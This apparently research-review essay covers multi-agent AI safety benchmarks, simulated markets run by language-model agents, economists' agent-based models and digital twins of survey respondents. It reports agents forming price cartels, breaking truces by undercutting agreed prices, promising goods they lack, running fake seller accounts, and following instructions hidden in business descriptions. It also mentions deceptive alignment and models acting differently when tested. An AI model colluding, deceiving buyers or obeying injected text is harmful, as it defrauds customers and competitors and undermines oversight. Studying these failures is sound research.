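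Dobbe attributes the narrow focus to the dominance in AI of people from software engineering and computer science, who approach safety with "the technical concepts and tools that are natural to these disciplines". This is very close to the method explanation, except that the obstacle is researchers' training. Economists have long studied markets they can't replicate, so if Dobbe is right, bringing in economists and accident investigators might help more than building another testbed.

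The earlier pricing example with four shops supports the criticism, because every agent worked as intended and the owners still lost money. But system safety may be hard to apply to such a market. Dobbe describes a system as a set of things that act together toward a common goal. A hospital fits this description, and its managers can redesign it. Rival shops have no common goal or manager, so an outsider, such as a regulator, would have to decide what a safe outcome is and persuade or force the owners to accept it.

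### What happened when tests became possible

A deceptively aligned model behaves safely during evaluation but pursues other goals once deployed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* traces the underlying distinction to a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, but the experiments it cites on deceptive behaviour in language models date from 2024. For about five years, then, researchers argued about a danger they had little means of testing.

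The early field worked largely in this way. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history built from 323 recorded events, calls the years 2005 to 2013 "a question without tools". Philosophy and strategy make up 67% of its events for those years. For 2024 to 2026 their share is 6%, and technical safety accounts for about 60%. The 67% comes from nine events, and the later years have more thorough records, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

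This history rules out the strongest version of the method explanation, that researchers ignore whatever they can't test. It is consistent with a weaker version, that people can argue about a risk without a testbed but do most of the work after they have one. That pattern is partly trivial, since nobody can publish an experiment before it is possible to run it.

The neglect may also explain the lack of methods. Researchers probably built tests for deceptive alignment because they already feared it. If they had feared gradual disempowerment as much, they might have tried harder to build tests for that too. Those tests would have been harder to build, though, because researchers can train a model to deceive but can't make a country's citizens lose influence over their government as an experiment.

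The *Taxonomy* survey catalogues 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents, published from 2023 to early 2026. Nine are mainly about multi-agent risks, more than for any other category, and eight of those nine date from 2025 or 2026. This seems to support the method explanation, because the benchmarks appeared once small groups of language-model agents became cheap enough to run.

But the timing also fits other explanations. Safety benchmarks for agents of all kinds multiplied in 2025, and all six on autonomy and control date from 2025 or 2026. Companies were deploying more agents in those years, which made the risks from their interactions more urgent and reliable cooperation more valuable. Melting Pot also weakens the method explanation, because it gave researchers a multi-agent testbed in 2021, yet both counts show little multi-agent safety work in the following years.

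The kinds of tests researchers built are more informative than the timing. Most of the nine benchmarks measure leaks of private information, attacks through compromised agents, or collusion. All nine run in closed test environments with a limited set of tools, and none tests cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads through many others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which builds its tests from simple two-player games, argues that earlier work tended to focus on conflict and missed miscoordination. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) reports finding no earlier study that combined AI, systemic risk and interaction among agents.

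So work grew fastest on problems that researchers could study by adapting single-model tests. Racing and the centralisation of power are not among the survey's ten risk categories, even though Saeri and colleagues' panel rated them about as severe as dangerous capabilities. The method explanation predicts this pattern, but so does the view that safety is engineering, since leaks and attacks are familiar engineering problems. Economists and political scientists have different tools and habits, so counting their work on AI risks could help separate the two explanations.

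## What experiments with markets and games of AI agents show

The AI agents in experimental markets run on the same language models that companies sell to shoppers and shops. Researchers therefore don't have to assume that the agents behave like real people, as they do when they use simulated people to learn about real ones. But the researchers still invent the market, including its customers, costs and rules.

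### One experiment from set-up to result

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that a team led by Microsoft built for such experiments. An assistant agent shops for each customer, and a service agent sells for each business. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants or contractors. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 businesses.

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. The assistant searches for businesses, asks them about prices and extras, receives proposals and pays for one. Its score is the customer's utility:

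U = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to the customer, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the items' average price. F is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. If the items cost $12 on average, V is $24. An assistant that pays $10 at a restaurant that provides everything scores $14. If the restaurant lacks the live music the customer asked for, the score is −$10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all purchases.

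Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules, such as buying from the cheapest restaurant that has the right dishes, and with the best possible choices. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible welfare. With ordinary keyword search, the leading models did worse but still beat the cheapest-restaurant rule. The agents chose worse from longer lists of search results, and going from three results to 100 lowered welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

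The most striking result is that assistants favored whichever proposal arrived first. They accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. That slightly overstates the result, because the ratio compares first proposals with third ones and does not measure how much better or cheaper a late offer would have to be to win. If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

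Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from faster replies than from better products. This is plausible, but the experiment could not show it happening. Neither side learned from earlier trades, so no restaurant could discover that faster replies won more sales and start replying faster. The experiment measured a tendency of individual assistants and the incentive it creates, but not how the market would respond to that incentive.

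### Price wars and fake sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which sellers respond to one another. Five firms, all run by the same language model, sold one product for 365 simulated days. Firms paid $1 per item and $2 a day in overhead. Each day, they set their prices and bought stock, and about 30 customers arrived. In the main version, each customer looked at three firms chosen at random and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of cash left the market for good.

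| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of item cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms cut their prices below $1 until most of them went bankrupt, and the survivor then charged more than three times the item's cost. Each percentage comes from three runs with 15 firms in total, so 87% means that 13 firms went bankrupt.

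In the earlier example with four shops, every price cut was profitable for the shop that made it. But a firm that charges 90 cents for something that costs $1 to replace loses money on every sale, whatever its rivals do. Unless it is clearing old stock or trying to outlast its rivals, it is making a mistake that a test of one agent could find and that more capable models may stop making.

Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their prices above cost even if rivals charged less. When three of the five firms got this instruction, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still went bankrupt. When all five got it, only one in 15 Gemini firms did. But when customers compared all five prices instead of three, over 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even though all five had the instruction. A likely reason is that the cheapest firm then attracts every customer while the other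 four keep paying overhead.

A second market experiment tested fraud. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, but a single agent secretly ran three, six or nine of the seller accounts and described poor cars as better ones. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the agent abandoned it and opened a new one with a rating of 0.8. Computer scientists call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. The fake accounts took less than 5% of revenue when there were three and 10–17% when there were nine. Buyers protected themselves partly by buying less. Their bids fell from about ten per round to six, though with nine fake accounts there were also only three honest sellers left.

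Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to counter both problems, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. In the price market, the survival rate of the trained firms' markets rose from 21% to 87%, and the survival rate of untrained rivals rose from 0% to 68%. Detection of fake sellers rose only slightly, from 88% to 92%. The trained agents faced only fixed copies of the original model, so the experiment does not show how they would do against rivals that adapt.

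The trained model ranked first of 20 models on the researchers' Economic Alignment Score, which averages market stability, resistance to fraud, firms' survival and profit. This is weak evidence of alignment, partly because the training rewarded closely related measures. The score also leaves out the price customers pay. The trained firms settled at about $2 per item, although five firms sharing 30 sales a day equally could each cover their overhead at about $1.33. Firms that all refuse to follow price cuts and charge well above their costs look rather like a cartel, and a competition regulator might prefer lower prices even if a few firms went bankrupt.

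### Copying a market with its history

Researchers can copy a simulated market partway through a run and change one thing in each copy. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with a market for second-hand goods. They filled it with 100 agents, gave them stock drawn from real eBay listings and let them trade for 30 simulated days. They then copied the market, switched 20 of the agents in each copy to a different model and ran each copy for seven more days. The 20 agents kept their stock, goals and trading history, while the other 80 stayed on the original model. There were 45 runs, one for each combination of three starting markets, five tested models and three sets of instructions.

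The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully, but all five models still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. When Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines, these attempts rose from 71 to 107, and every model made more of them. An evaluator can see the problem only by comparing a seller's conversations with its stock.

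The platform's rules made this failure easy. When a seller accepted an offer, the platform did not reserve the item, because Wang and colleagues wanted to imitate sellers who arrange deals by message. Reserving items automatically could prevent many of the double promises without any change to the models.

A third set of instructions told the 20 agents to exploit other traders. The share of sellers' deals that went through despite a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but for GPT-5.5 only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from items the sellers had never held.

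The simulation does not model buyers walking away after they look at the goods. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated earnings, assuming that every inspection reveals the problem and that the buyer then refuses to pay. Weekly earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under the instructions to exploit. Whether dishonesty pays in this market thus depends almost entirely on an assumption about buyers.

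*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) put 20 different models in competition as shopkeepers. In each of six rounds, the models bid for scarce stock, set prices and wrote a slogan that affected which customers noticed their shop. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a profit of 36,589 from a starting sum of 22,500, while many others barely broke even. Zheng and colleagues call this "winner-take-most", but the four largest shops' combined share only grew from 23% to 33%, compared with the 20% that four of 20 equal shops would have. Running the same market with copies of one model would also help to interpret these results.

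Since every shop ran a different model, the experiment can't separate the effects of the market from differences in the models' abilities. One model never submitted a valid bid, so it never sold anything. A useful comparison would run twenty copies of one model, because if inequality still grew, differences between models could not be the whole cause.

### Why some agents collude and others start price wars

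In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, AI agents often try to fix prices instead of starting price wars. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. TechFeed explains that the agents can email, trade with and pay one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the later Opus 4.8 did this less. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 was the only model in its Arena match to propose collusion, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

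A round in July 2026 had both collusion and undercutting. Drinks cost the agents $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

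Agents can also collude without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion. Karten and colleagues cite experiments in which simple programs learned by trial and error to charge above-competitive prices. Another study they cite found that the design of the pricing algorithm could determine whether prices ended up near the competitive or the monopoly level. Some language models show the opposite problem, destructive undercutting, but Karten and colleagues are wrong to attribute it to language models in general. The Arena agents, which also ran on language models, are counterexamples, and so are Karten and colleagues' own Sonnet firms, none of which went bankrupt when customers compared three prices.

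A simple calculation helps explain when collusion lasts. Suppose three machines share 300 customers a day equally at Sol's proposed price of $2.15. At a profit of $0.65 per sale, each earns $65 a day. A machine that charges $2.14 might take all the customers and earn 300 × $0.64 = $192. If its rivals respond the next day by permanently cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing more. Keeping to the agreement would have earned it $195 in three days, so cheating pays only if the agreement would have ended sooner. With five machines, each earns $39 a day from the agreement, and it takes five days to reach $195. In general, if there are n sellers and rivals take r days to respond, the agreement has to last about n × r days to be worth keeping.

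Several features of Agent Bazaar make such an agreement difficult:

- It has five firms, compared with three machines in the July round. Bansal and colleagues cite studies in which pairs of language models colluded.
- Its firms can't send messages. Messages aren't necessary for collusion, but they let agents agree on a price at once instead of finding it by trial and error.
- Each firm sees only a sample of rivals' prices from the previous day and three days of its own history, so it may not notice who cut prices or learn that cuts provoke retaliation.
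- The simulation takes 5% of every firm's cash each day, which makes it hard to build up reserves for a price war.

These differences could explain the opposite results, but we don't know which ones matter. Karten and colleagues varied the model and the number of prices each customer compared, and both had large effects. None of these experiments switched messages on and off while keeping the rest of the market the same. Running Agent Bazaar with two, three and five firms, with and without messages, would be a fairly direct test.

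The two results may also be stages of one process. In Agent Bazaar, undercutting removed most Gemini firms and gave the survivor a monopoly. In the July round, Sol needed an agreement at $2.15 before it could profit from undercutting that price. A researcher who stopped either simulation early would have described the market differently.

### The case against more prisoner's dilemmas

Many tests of cooperation among AI agents use much smaller games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. GovSim, from 2024, had groups of language-model agents manage a shared resource that they could use up. The agents used the resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

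The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a November 2025 essay by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that another round of such games is unlikely to help. One reason is that the games are too simple to support conclusions about real situations. In more complicated games, though, it is hard to tell whether an agent was uncooperative or just bad at the task. Market-Bench has this problem, since a shop may fail because its model misunderstood the customers or wrote its bid in the wrong format.

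Language models are also sensitive to framing. If an agent cooperates in a story about friends but betrays in one about business with the same payoffs, we learn little about how it responds to payoffs. Famous games almost certainly appear in the models' training data, so an agent may be repeating what people have written about the prisoner's dilemma. This is less of a problem with markets for tacos and used cars, though the training data also contains a lot about shops, cartels and price wars.

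Tilli also argued that agents were not yet very good at pursuing goals. An agent might cooperate only because it fails to see how to gain from betrayal, and researchers might mistake this for safe behaviour. That objection is weaker now, because an agent that proposes a price floor and then undercuts it by one cent has evidently seen how to gain from betrayal.

Tilli's last objection, that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, applies to markets at least as much as to small games. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* states that the models in the July round knew they were in a simulation, but also reports a caution from Andon Labs' co-founder that it is less clear whether models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. The error could go in either direction. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in a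 real shop, but one that thinks it is playing a business game might treat lying as part of the game and still be honest with real customers.

Tilli proposes testing the properties of agents instead, such as whether an agent keeps commitments when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, whether it can judge who is trustworthy, and whether it would accept a loss to leave others worse off. Researchers would measure how much of each property an agent has and find out how that property affects groups. They could measure one property with many different tasks, so that the result doesn't depend on a single scenario, and some of these tasks would be harder to recognise as tests.

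Bansal and colleagues' study of proposals already resembles a property test, since it measured how strongly each model favours the first offer. Linking properties to outcomes is harder, because the link can change from market to market. In Agent Bazaar, Sonnet's way of setting prices kept every firm in business when customers compared three prices, but not when they compared five. Researchers would have to establish the link for many kinds of market, which would still require simulations.

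Tilli accepts much of this. She recommends using simulations to check whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcome, which differs from grading agents on their behavior in one game. She also worries that results may depend on how researchers define the properties, and asks whether a missing or badly defined property would make earlier work obsolete. An agent might also show a property in one group but not in another. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 version of the argument, therefore adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents. This makes the list more realistic, but researchers lose some of the convenience of testing one agent at a time.

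### From a simulated market to a real one

The habits of individual agents probably carry over to real markets better than the sizes of the effects do. An assistant that takes the first acceptable offer from a simulated restaurant is reading much the same kind of text that a real restaurant's agent would send. But an 87% bankruptcy rate depends on the overhead, the tax on cash and the number of prices each customer sees, all of which Karten and colleagues chose for a simulation.

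Changing the model can reverse a result, as the difference between Gemini and Sonnet firms shows. In Bansal and colleagues' market, dishonest businesses could hide instructions in their descriptions telling assistants to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o often sent every payment to the dishonest business. A real market will contain a mixture of models, whereas in Agent Bazaar's comparison of Gemini, GPT and Sonnet, all five firms ran on the same model. New versions also arrive faster than most research can follow. Andon Labs reported in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 colluded less, and in June that Fable 5 formed cartels.

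A market's rules may be easier to change than the models that trade in it. A platform can reserve items, limit messages between competing sellers or make new accounts expensive to open. Simulations seem a good way to compare such rules, because researchers can run the same agents under each one. But the comparison is only reliable if the agents respond to the rules as they would in a real market. Sellers who can't email one another may learn to signal through their prices, and a simulation of a week or a month may be too short to show this.

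The experiments mostly leave out the agents' owners. A shopkeeper whose agent sold below cost for a week would probably notice and switch it off, which might stop the kind of price war that ruins simulated firms. The owner of an agent in a profitable cartel has less reason to intervene, though owners can face legal penalties for price-fixing. A simulated agent faces no such penalties unless the designers include fines. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards price-fixing anyway.

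Researchers could check some of this against real trades. Wang and colleagues cite Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which agents bought and sold real goods for their users over one week. If a simulator with the same models, goods and instructions predicted the prices and broken promises in such a market before anyone had seen the results, researchers would have more reason to trust its other predictions.

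## What economics learned from its dispute over agent-based models

Economists have argued for decades about agent-based models, simulations in which people and firms follow written rules. Researchers could use the same method to simulate an economy where AI does much of the work. They would face the objections economists raised, but could also use the tests that answered some of them.

### How an agent-based model works

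The best-known example in economics is probably Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, from the 1960s. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, describe a version on a grid of 50 by 50 sites. It has the parts that most such models share:

1. Individuals. Equal numbers of red and blue households live on the grid.
2. Rules. A household is content if at least three of its eight neighbours have its own colour. If not, it moves to a site where it would be content.
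3. A schedule. The computer checks the households in some order, moves the discontented ones and starts again.
4. An initial state, such as a random scatter of colours.
5. Repeated runs. The same initial state and the same random numbers always give the same result, so researchers vary both and look at the range of results.
6. A comparison with data. Axtell and Farmer set the final grid beside a map of Buffalo, New York, from the 2010 census and note a "gross similarity".

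Most households are content at the start. If each of a household's eight neighbours is equally likely to be red or blue, the chance that two or fewer share its colour is (1 + 8 + 28)/256, or about 14%. But when a discontented red household leaves, each of its red neighbours loses a red neighbour, and some of them become discontented too. The household also settles where reds are already fairly common. One move leads to others until the grid separates into large red and blue areas, although no household wanted that much segregation.

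Axtell and Farmer describe each run of an agent-based model as a sufficiency theorem, meaning it proves that a particular outcome follows if agents start in given states and follow given rules. Schelling's model therefore proves that mild preferences for similar neighbors are enough to produce segregation, but not that they produced it in Buffalo, where strong prejudice or discrimination by lenders could have led to a similar pattern.

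### The objections and the replies

Some of the best replies to economists' objections come from a much more detailed model, of the housing market in Washington, D.C. Farmer (2025) describes it in *Quantitative agent-based models*. Each month, up to 100,000 simulated households decide whether to rent, buy or sell, and banks decide whom to lend to. Sellers ask for slightly more than similar houses recently sold for. If a house doesn't sell after a month or so, the seller cuts the price by about 10%, and keeps cutting until the house sells or the seller gives up.

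One objection is that a model with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, can fit almost anything. Trying ten values for each parameter takes 1,000 combinations with three parameters but 10 billion with ten, so researchers can't explore them all. They also have little data to narrow the choice. Farmer estimates that the quarterly record since the Second World War has only about 300 points, and reports that a student compressed the standard series into about 500 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph. Conventional models have this problem too, since a leading one has at least 40 parameters.

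A better reply is to set each parameter from separate data. Farmer's team took households' housing budgets from census records and sellers' habits from property listings, without looking at the price history they hoped to explain. They then simulated the years 1997 to 2010. The model reproduced the housing bubble reasonably well, though its bubble peaked too early and prices rose a little too high. The team supplied the actual migration figures and lending conditions for those years, so this was not a pure forecast.

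Even with few parameters, different sets of rules can fit the same data. Many modellers check only that their model reproduces some broad patterns, such as a few very large firms among many small ones. Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior*, complain that validation often stays at "a rather rudimentary level". Checking more outcomes at once eliminates more of the wrong sets of rules, though some could still pass. Farmer's team, for example, compared nine features of the Washington market with the record, including home ownership as well as prices.

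People can also be less than fully rational in many ways. Standard models assume that people make the best choice they can with the information they have, which leaves modellers little freedom in how they represent behaviour. Without that assumption, a simulated firm might repeat last year's output, extend the recent trend or copy its most profitable rival. QuantEcon, an economics teaching project, traces the usual name for this problem, the "wilderness" of bounded rationality, to Sims (1980).

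The best reply is to find out how people actually decide. Property records, for example, show sellers starting high and cutting their prices in steps. Farmer also argues that full rationality is a sensible assumption only for easy problems. Children soon learn to force a draw at noughts and crosses, but nobody has worked out perfect play in chess. This is a good reason to doubt the standard assumption, but it doesn't settle which rule a modeller should use instead.

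The Lucas critique is that people may change their behaviour when policy changes. Suppose a government announces a tax on house sales that starts in January. Sellers may cut their prices faster in December, but simulated sellers with a fixed 10% rule will not. Farmer's answer is to use agents that learn, train them under the old policy and again under the new one, and compare the results. However, there are many learning methods, so researchers again have to choose among many ways to model behaviour.

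The last objection is that a complicated model's results may be impossible to explain. Researchers can look for an explanation by rerunning the simulation with one thing changed. When Farmer's team held interest rates at their initial level, the simulated bubble shrank. When they kept lending policy as it was in 1997, the bubble almost disappeared. They concluded that looser lending was the main cause, though this is only as reliable as the model's rules.

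Researchers can also build a model small enough to understand fully. Farmer describes one in which a bank and an investment fund trade a single asset. The bank borrows more when prices have recently been calm, as international banking rules recommended, and its buying pushes the price up. Eventually it has borrowed so much that a small fall in the price forces it to sell, which lowers the price further and causes a crash. If the bank measures how much prices have moved over the previous two years, the cycle repeats about every ten years, even without outside shocks. The model is a simple example of a structural risk, because the bank causes the crash by following a recommended safety rule.

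### Why the method stayed marginal

Farmer writes that US economics departments have essentially no agent-based modellers and that publishing such work in top economics journals is virtually impossible. He attributes this to fierce opposition from mainstream economists. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics*, a blog post by an economist who has used the method, puts more of the blame on the modellers.

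According to the post, a 1996 book by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell impressed readers by showing that markets could emerge from very short programs. Enthusiasts then published many promises about the method but few useful models. Anyone could learn the basic software in a week, so weak papers were easy to produce. The post is by a reviewer who read at least 100 papers in five years. He does not recall learning anything from them, though he suspects that journals sent him few of the best ones. Some papers described their results at length but said almost nothing about the model's rules.

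The post gives most weight to a change in economics. Cheap computers made simulations possible, but they also made data much easier to collect and analyse. Economists became less interested in new theories and more interested in measuring effects, and agent-based models rarely made predictions that were easy to test.

Mainstream economists also gain from sharing a model because, as *Core models in macroeconomics* (2020) points out, common assumptions let them communicate efficiently. Readers of an agent-based paper may have to learn a new set of rules before they can follow it. Large models also need large teams, which are unusual in economics (the Washington model had thirteen authors). Farmer says modellers need money to build models that beat the standard ones but can't get it until they have done so.

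Farmer's view and the post's could both be right. Sethi (2010) identified quality control as an obstacle to the acceptance of agent-based models. If economists had no agreed way to tell good models from bad ones, editors had reason to distrust them all, and good modellers had no way to prove the editors wrong until they could test their models with forecasts.

### Forecasting years the models had not seen

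To test a forecasting method, researchers give it data up to some date, let it forecast what came next and compare the forecasts with the record. They usually measure accuracy by the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − actual)²)

A useful method should beat a simple baseline. A common baseline, AR(1), predicts next quarter's growth as a constant plus a fixed fraction of this quarter's growth. In the comparisons below, a 30% gain means the method's error is 30% smaller than the baseline's.

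*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) credits Poledna and colleagues (2023) with the first agent-based model of a whole economy to compete with standard forecasting models on data not used to fit it. Earlier models usually represented a generic economy, whereas this one simulated Austria's. Poledna and colleagues matched the starting states of the simulated firms and households to Austria's national accounts, and took the parameters directly from data or estimated them from past records.

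Hommes and Poledna (2023), in *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*, adapted the model to the euro area. Each agent stood for a thousand people or businesses, and the 2019 version had about 343,000 households and 23,000 firms. They ran the model 500 times from each of 48 starting quarters between 2005 and 2016, and averaged the 500 forecasts from each quarter for the next three years.

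They also tested a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the standard kind at central banks. In it, households and firms plan rationally, and booms and slumps come mainly from outside shocks. The table gives each model's gain over AR(1). For the agent-based model, it uses the version in which firms can borrow only against their assets.

| Forecast horizon | GDP: agent-based / DSGE | Household consumption: agent-based / DSGE | Inflation: agent-based / DSGE |
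|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 5.4% / 9.5% | −17.7% / −15.0% | −4.4% / −5.4% |
| 1 year | 30.4% / 34.0% | 3.9% / −18.9% | −5.9% / −5.5% |
| 3 years | 70.3% / 69.4% | 27.4% / 6.3% | −4.6% / −40.6% |

Hommes and Poledna conclude that their model outperforms the DSGE model. That seems fair for consumption over longer horizons, but for GDP (total output) the two are nearly tied. None of the agent-based model's GDP gains over AR(1) is statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level. The three-year gain has a p-value of 0.15, so a gain at least that large would occur about 15% of the time if the two methods were equally accurate. The 48 forecasts overlap, and many cover the same recession, so they provide much less evidence than 48 independent forecasts would.

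The gain also depends on the baseline. Hommes and Poledna compared the same forecasts with a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model in which several economic series help predict one another. The three-year GDP gain then fell from 70.3% to 52.5%. For forecasts that started around the financial crisis, the agent-based model's error was 59% larger than the VAR's one quarter ahead but 53% smaller three years ahead, during the slow recovery.

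Wiese and colleagues ran a broader test with a new model that included a housing market and more varied households. They calibrated it separately for each of the 38 OECD countries, most of which are rich, and forecast from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017. With one calibration method, the model's GDP forecasts improved on those of AR(1) by 41% at one quarter, 43% at one year and 62% at three years. With another, the improvements were 49%, 44% and 50%.

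In this test, Poledna and colleagues' model did 3%, 9% and 10% worse than AR(1) on GDP at the same horizons, but about 30% better on investment. Differences in scoring may explain part of the contrast with the euro-area result. Hommes and Poledna averaged many runs before measuring the error, which cancels out some of the randomness, whereas Wiese and colleagues measured the error of each run and took the median.

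The new model's results are impressive, but there are reasons for caution. Wiese and colleagues chose the seven parameters to calibrate according to how much each affected forecasting performance. If they measured those effects on the test years, the test was not fully independent. A separate statistical comparison favoured the new model over the older one in about 65% of cases, a less decisive win than the forecast errors suggest. Wiese and colleagues also did not include a DSGE model for comparison.

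The calibration also gives reason to doubt that the individual detail helped much. Firms in the model can adjust their plans to their own growth forecasts, and their prices to their own costs and demand. In the best-fitting version, these adjustments had zero weight in all 38 countries. A model can evidently forecast a whole economy well without describing each firm's decisions in much detail, so good forecasts are weak evidence that its rules for individuals are right.

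Farmer said in 2025 that agent-based models can match mainstream ones, but that nobody has established whether they can beat them. Matching them may be a modest achievement, since *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) cites earlier findings that DSGE models are no more accurate than simple benchmarks more than one quarter ahead. Still, the Bank of Canada now uses an agent-based model alongside conventional ones for advice on monetary policy, and the central banks of England, Hungary, Italy and Spain are developing their own.

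Choosing a model's starting state remains an unsolved problem. Records of every household and firm are rarely available, so modellers must invent plausible details that add up to the national totals. Axtell and Farmer explain that if these details don't fit together, the simulated economy first goes through an artificial adjustment that spoils the forecast.

### Four lessons for simulations of AI

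Suppose researchers want to simulate what happens to wages as firms replace staff with AI. The economists' experience suggests four rules.

1. Take the agents' rules from independent data. Researchers could estimate how quickly firms adopt AI from purchasing and payroll records. They should not choose a speed because it gives a believable unemployment rate. If language models play the workers and managers, researchers also need evidence that they behave like the people they represent.
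2. Beat a simple baseline, and preferably several. If assuming that wages will grow as fast as last year gives equally good forecasts, the simulation's extra detail has not yet proved useful.
3. Vary every assumption, including apparent technicalities such as the order in which agents act. Ten assumptions with two options each give 1,024 versions of a model, and running each version 500 times takes 512,000 runs. This is feasible when agents follow simple rules but much harder when each agent is a language model. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) applies sensitivity analysis, the general name for such checks, to an established model of a whole economy.
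4. Publish the code and data, as Hommes and Poledna did. A written summary can easily leave out the rule that produces the result.

Researchers can follow all four rules and still lack the test that did most to change economists' minds.

### An economy with no history

Hommes and Poledna could test their model as if it were forecasting in 2005 because the following years had already happened. No economy has yet run mostly on AI, so there is no record of one to test a model against.

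Data from the early years of AI adoption can't replace it. Imagine two models in which wages rise by 1% for every five percentage points of work that AI takes over. In one, this continues indefinitely. In the other, wages start to collapse once AI does half of all work, much as in the simple model that Kulveit and colleagues sketched. If AI has taken over 20% of work so far, both models fit the data equally well, and their forecasts are identical until AI's share reaches half.

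Unprecedented events can sometimes be forecast. On 8 May 2020, during the first Covid lockdown, Farmer and colleagues predicted that British GDP would be down 21.5% in the second quarter. The eventual figure was 22.1%. With no earlier pandemic to fit their model to, they used data on occupations to estimate who would be unable to work, and asked industry experts which supplies each of 52 industries could do without for two months. They then simulated, day by day, how shortages and lost orders would spread from one industry to another.

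This worked partly because a steel mill needs the same materials during a lockdown as before it. Farmer says the model was in a sense not agent-based, because no agents made decisions. The researchers could largely ignore how people would adapt over a few months. But firms, workers and governments will have years to adapt to AI, and how they adapt may largely determine the outcome.

A good forecasting record does not show that a model can predict the effects of a policy. *Economic World Model* (2026) distinguishes forecasting tests, which check whether a model reproduces what happened, from counterfactual experiments, which check whether it responds sensibly to an intervention. Whether a tax on automation would protect wages is a counterfactual question. The agent-based and DSGE models forecast euro-area GDP about equally well but rest on very different assumptions about how people think,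 so their predictions about such a tax could still differ.

Researchers can at least test a model's parts separately, using historical evidence on how quickly firms adopted earlier technologies and how long laid-off workers took to find new jobs. They can also publish forecasts for the coming year, then restart the model from the latest data and forecast again. These forecasts would expose some bad models early, but they couldn't distinguish between the two wage models above until AI was doing about half of all work.

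## Whether language models reproduce the answers and choices of individual people

Researchers can use language models to simulate how the public responds to AI without writing a rule for every situation, but the models may not behave as real people would. The most direct test is to simulate specific people and compare the simulated answers with the real people's answers.

### How researchers make a digital twin

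A digital twin is a language model set up to answer as one particular person. The model usually needs no extra training. Researchers give it a description of the person in the prompt and ask how that person would answer a question.

A short description, or demographic persona, lists facts such as age, education and political party. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the model much longer descriptions, of about 128,000 characters, which contained each person's answers to over 500 questions about personality, mental abilities, economic preferences and other matters.

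In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and took it again two weeks later. The second round provided a benchmark, because people don't always repeat their own answers.

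In the 2024 version of the study, twins built from the interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. This score is the share of answers the twins matched divided by the share people repeated. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 68%, the score is 68/80, or 85%. Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

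### A test with new questions

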